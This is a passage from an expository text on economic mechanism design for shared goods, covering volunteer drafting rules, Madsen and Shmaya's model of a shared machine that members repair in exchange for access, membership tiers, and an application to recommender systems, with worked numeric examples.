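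A milder rule would draft someone from the whole group, not just the non-volunteers, when too few people volunteer. This protects people who don't volunteer, but it removes much of the reason to volunteer. Goldlücke and Tröger show that nobody volunteers under this rule unless the threshold satisfies the condition for very large groups, even when the group is small. In the example, the threshold would have to be at least 3, which is too high for a group of three neighbours, so none of them would volunteer. The milder rule is still the best two-answer rule if members can insist on a random draft after seeing how many people have volunteered. In large groups, it too comes close to the ideal.

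For a pleasant task, such as a coveted assignment, the designer must discourage unsuitable people from applying. The best rule gives the task to an applicant if few enough people apply, and otherwise to someone who did not apply.

### A shared machine that keeps breaking down

If the group can withhold the good, it can reward contributors with access. Norman's entry fees do this with money. Madsen and Shmaya study contributions in kind. In their example, members benefit from a machine only while it works and can help repair it only while it is broken.

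The group is so large that each member is a negligible part of it. A member gets u per unit of time spent using the machine and loses c per unit of time spent repairing it. The machine breaks down at rate ρ, so it works for 1/ρ units of time on average between repairs. Each repair takes one unit of contributions per head on average. If Q is the fraction of time that the machine works, contributions must average ρQ per member. Nobody can use the machine more than a fraction Q of the time or contribute more than a fraction 1 − Q of the time.

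Consider first an organizer who knows everyone's cost and can give orders. Extra use costs nothing, so everyone should have full access, and the members with the lowest costs should do the repairs. Suppose u is 0.8 for everyone, ρ is 1 and costs are uniform between 0 and 1. If everyone with a cost below y contributes whenever the machine is broken, contributions average y(1 − Q). They must equal Q, so Q = y/(1 + y). The contributors' costs average y²/2 per member while the machine is broken, so the average payoff is

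0.8Q − (1 − Q)y²/2 = (0.8y − y²/2)/(1 + y).

This is highest when 0.8 − y = y²/2, which gives y = 0.61. The machine then works 38 percent of the time and the average payoff is 0.19.

A repair gives each member a benefit of 0.8 on average before the next breakdown, but the group already averages 0.19 per unit of time under this scheme. Having the machine fixed immediately is therefore worth only 0.8 − 0.19 = 0.61 more, so members with costs between 0.61 and 0.8 do no repairs.

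### When members can leave

Under the ideal scheme, everyone with a cost between 0.49 and 0.61 would rather leave. For example, a member with a cost of 0.6 gets 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.30 from using the machine but bears a cost of 0.62 × 0.6 = 0.37.

An organizer who knows the costs can prevent this by reducing these members' duties until they just break even. In the best scheme of this kind, members with costs up to 0.49 contribute whenever the machine is broken, those with costs between 0.49 and 0.63 contribute part of the time, and the rest contribute nothing. The average payoff falls by less than half a percent, and the machine still works 38 percent of the time. Oddly, though, members with intermediate costs get a net payoff of zero, while those with higher costs get 0.30.

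Letting members leave can even make the machine work more often. In an example by Madsen and Shmaya with three types of member, it raises the share of time the machine works from 26.7 to 28.6 percent. A more reliable machine is worth more to its users, so they will put up with more repair work, and the organizer can rely more heavily on those with low costs.

### When costs are private as well

If the organizer cannot observe costs, everyone who contributes, including the members in the middle, will claim to have high costs. The organizer must therefore give less access to anyone who contributes less.

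Even this fails in the example. Suppose members must contribute p units of time for each unit of use. Those with costs up to 0.8/p will join. If p is at least 0.8, they make up a share 0.8/p of the population, so contributions always average 0.8 for each unit of working time. If p is lower, everyone joins but contributions average only p. Both amounts are below the 1 needed to run the machine. Offering several levels of access doesn't help, because any such menu raises no more than an average of the amounts raised at single values of p. The machine therefore never runs, and private costs alone reduce the average payoff from 0.19 to zero.

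If the machine were sturdier, with ρ = 0.6, the organizer could solve the problem by asking everyone to help whenever the machine was broken. It would then work 62.5 percent of the time, and even a member with a cost of 1 would gain. The average payoff would be 0.31, close to the ideal of 0.32, and the organizer would not need to find out each member's cost.

When members differ more widely, it can help to offer two membership tiers. Madsen and Shmaya give an example with a breakdown rate of 1 in which everyone's cost is 1, but a third of the members get a benefit of 5 from the machine, a third get 1 and a third get 0.1. The best scheme looks like this:

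| Benefit from use | Time spent using the machine | Time spent contributing | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 70% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Members with a benefit of 5 are willing to contribute 70 percent of the time because the lower tier would give them the same payoff, 5 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the lower tier offered more access on the same terms, they would switch to it.

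With only the upper tier, the machine would work 25 percent of the time and each member of that tier would get 0.5. The organizer could not ask them for more, since they would already be contributing whenever the machine was broken. The lower tier's members do some extra repair work and only break even, but the machine works more often, which is worth 0.3 to each member of the upper tier.

Madsen and Shmaya prove that more than two tiers are never necessary. They treat the organizer as a seller who offers access in return for contributions. If contributions were unlimited, a single price would be best, as with a large group's entry fee. But here nobody can contribute more than a fraction 1 − Q of the time, and this limit adds at most one option to the best menu.

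Recommender systems, such as those of Netflix, Amazon and Spotify, motivated the model. The machine works when the system has enough data on the current catalogue to make good personal recommendations, and it breaks down when new items replace old ones. Users contribute by trying untested items, some of which they will dislike. On this interpretation, a platform could offer two settings, one with better recommendations and more untested items, and the other with worse recommendations and fewer untested items. Madsen and Shmaya assume that the platform wants to maximize its users' welfare and cannot pay them.

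Users can ignore a recommendation, so obedience is again a problem. The platform can deal with this by not revealing which items are untested. Users then follow its recommendations as long as these are good enough on average, so only the interim participation constraint matters. By contrast, a neighbour whom an organizer asks to clear a path knows how burdensome the task will be.

### What a dishonest answer costs

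A volunteer-based organization (VBO) can neither compel its members to contribute nor control access to the good. Members volunteer because the group may otherwise fail. The other two designs replace this risk with a different one.

| Design | What members risk by claiming to be unwilling | What the organizer must control |
|---|---|---|
| VBO | The group fails | Nothing beyond its recommendations |
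| Multiple volunteers | A worse person does the job, or they have to do it themselves | Who does the job |
| Membership tiers | They lose some or all of their access | Who can use the good |

Group size affects these risks differently. In very large groups, the risk of failure is too weak to sustain a VBO if the threshold grows too fast. But when only one person has to work, asking for more volunteers reduces each volunteer's expected burden faster than it reduces their influence. Goldlücke and Tröger expect, but do not prove, that a group with several jobs to assign should likewise ask for more volunteers than it has jobs. They also cite a 2020 study by De Jaegher of a good that the group can fail to produce. In some cases where nobody would otherwise contribute, a commitment to go ahead only with one more contributor than necessary restores some contributions.

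The loss of access falls entirely on the person who claims to be unwilling, so it is just as effective in a group of a million as in a group of ten. Unlike the other two risks, it deters people even when their own answer has no effect on the group's outcome. Its drawback is that the organizer must regularly exclude people. In the two-tier example, a third of the members never use the machine and another third use it only two thirds of the time that it works, although letting them all in would cost nothing.
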